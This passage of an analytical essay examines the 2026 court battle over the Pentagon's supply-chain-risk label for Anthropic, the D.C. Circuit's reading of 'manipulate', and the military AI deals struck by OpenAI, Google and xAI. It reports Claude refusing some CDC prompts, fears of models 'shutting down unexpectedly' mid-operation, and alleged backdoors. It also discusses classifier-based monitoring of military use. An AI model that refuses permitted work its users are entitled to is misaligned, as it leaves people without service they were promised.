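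### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures in March 2026 and ruled against most of them in August. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, and so could have stopped buying Claude, but found the punishment it added unlawful.

She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that the company was increasingly hostile in the press. The restrictions had been in place for two years, yet nobody in government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

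The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly change the model's behaviour whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause alone would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252. Michael had warned in his memo of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war, but the record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do this. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials were meanwhile discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

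Lin's ruling also removed the wider penalties, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Why the appeals court ruled for the government

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had already shown some reluctance to intervene when it refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

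The September judgment, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion's explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks, even if the company's intentions were noble.

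Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivering it, but this did not change the result. The majority pointed out that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves when training it. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such incident, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and it worked with Anthropic to fix the problem.

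A refusal could matter much more in a war. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's concern about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

The majority also disagreed with Lin about the government's motives. In its view, Hegseth excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation. The majority considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had later put its case to Hegseth and he had rejected it.

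The two courts applied different laws, and Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Their factual findings are also easier to reconcile than they seem. Anthropic can't interfere with a copy of Claude the department is already running, as Lin found, but it does influence how the next version behaves.

The majority was right that the military can't be certain how a model trained by someone else will behave, but this is true of every supplier. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms, and deleting them would not have changed Claude's weights. The majority answered that the argument over the terms had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. That is a reason to distrust a supplier, but accepting it means treating an honest disagreement about a contract as evidence of a security risk.

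### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the hearing, she had said she could see no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

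Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. That risk may be the ruling's most important effect on use restrictions. A supplier that insists on such limits has always risked losing the contract, but now it may also lose work with every other defence contractor that wants to use its product for the department. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

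In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. This argument supports Henderson's interpretation, but it may not persuade judges who think a law's text matters more than what legislators said about it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who show no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since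 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

The section 4713 designation remains in force in the meantime. As MeriTalk explained in April, it stops companies from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Lin's ruling leaves those companies free to use Claude for other work.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

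The extracts OpenAI published tie these limits closely to existing law. The department may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or its own policy requires human control. Its main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban them but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. That term is more restrictive, although the word "intentional" leaves room for argument about whether it covers data collected incidentally.

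OpenAI relies more heavily on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. It operates its own classifiers, and employees with security clearances help oversee the work. OpenAI said this would let it independently verify that nobody had crossed its limits. If so, it has a considerable advantage over Anthropic, which could not see anything the department did with Claude Gov.

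Critics replied that the limits mostly repeat the law, and that the department can rewrite its own policy on weapons. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so relaxing them later would not change the limits. This would be valuable because it would stop the customer from widening the permitted purpose on its own. But the public has seen only extracts of the contract, and the protection would work only if OpenAI were willing to enforce it against a customer that had just punished another supplier.

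In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but there are good reasons to doubt how much the controls can verify. Keeping a model off a drone doesn't stop someone from sending the drone a list of targets the model generated in a data centre. A classifier might detect a request to rank targets in satellite images, but it can't verify whether an officer checks the ranking before anyone fires. It also may not be able to determine whether a file of people's movements describes foreign soldiers or American protesters.

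OpenAI's controls also make the department's complaint about Anthropic harder to understand. If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had under the Claude Gov arrangement. If the department mainly feared a sudden refusal, it should have found OpenAI's controls more worrying. It seems to have cared at least as much about who had the final say under the contract.

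### What other developers accepted

Anthropic was the only one of the model developers to refuse the department's standard, according to Axios. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted it for classified work before the February deadline. Google reportedly followed in April, with a contract covering "any lawful government purpose". According to press accounts, the contract describes Google's AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

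Google's reported wording resembles purpose specification without the rule on compatible use. Both parties have written down what the system is not for. That might embarrass an official who ignored it, but Google has apparently given up the right to act if one does.

If a government has several willing suppliers, one developer's restriction may change whose model the government uses without changing what the government does. Hegseth made much the same point when he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. Still, Anthropic had some bargaining power. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still negotiating after Trump announced the ban. If the leading developers had all insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have found it much harder to refuse.

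### A clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed its own standard AI clause in March 2026. The draft gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft would have gone further than Hegseth's demand for contract language, because it covered the model's behaviour as well as the supplier's contractual restrictions.

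Under the same draft, suppliers could use the government's data to perform the contract but not to train models for other customers. The GSA was therefore asking for something like purpose limitation for the government's data while rejecting it for the supplier's model.

In June the GSA revised the clause to limit the government's use to the purposes of the contract. Suppose a pensions agency buys a model to answer letters from the public and later wants to use it to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. The March wording would have allowed this without a new agreement if it was lawful. Under the June wording, the agency would need a contract that covered fraud investigations, so someone would have to write the new purpose down and the supplier could refuse it.

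This clause comes closer to the original data protection rule than any of the known military terms, because it states what the government may do rather than what it may not. But its strength depends on how agencies describe their purposes. A contract "to support the agency's mission" would allow the fraud investigations, and a supplier eager for the work might not object. The claimants would have no say either way. The clause also has no effect until it is included in signed contracts.

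### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government has a serious argument that this decision doesn't belong to a company. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but nobody elected Amodei. A military that depends on dozens of suppliers can't plan an operation if each one sets and interprets its own list of forbidden uses. Another supplier's chief executive might also sympathise with a hostile power and use the same kind of clause to stop the army from defending an ally.

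Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on work essential to military operations while keeping control over lawful uses. Amodei agreed with part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

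A supplier that states its terms before signing doesn't take a decision away from the department, which can reject the terms and buy from someone else. Amodei even offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's argument is strongest against restrictions that a supplier reinterprets during an operation, which is why the proposed telephone call for exceptions was a poor idea. The argument is weaker against two fixed limits that the department had accepted for two years.

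The best argument for Anthropic's position is that "lawful" permits too much. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. When analysts had to examine these records by hand, the time it took limited how many people they could follow. A capable model could read all the records and assemble a profile of nearly everyone. Germany's Constitutional Court restricted this kind of combined analysis in the Hesse case, but the United States has no comparably broad rule.

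Secrecy makes the gap harder to close through the courts. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the challengers couldn't show the government was likely to intercept their communications. Government lawyers may therefore be the only people who ever consider whether a classified use of AI is lawful. The customer then judges its own compliance with an any-lawful-use clause, much as the prosecutors did in Mainz.

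Neither argument makes a developer's contract a good substitute for legislation. Anthropic's surveillance restriction protected only Americans, and the company said it objected to autonomous weapons because of the technology's current limits. It could also have dropped either restriction without asking the public, as OpenAI and Google had done with their earlier commitments on military work.

If Congress banned some kinds of AI surveillance or required a person to approve each lethal strike, every contract that permits "any lawful use" would carry the same limits, and no supplier could win a contract by offering to ignore them. Elected officials would make the decision, as the government says they should. But secrecy could still hide a breach in a classified programme, so Congress would also have to give an independent inspector access to the records. The EU's AI Act is no model for such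 a law because it exempts military and national security systems.
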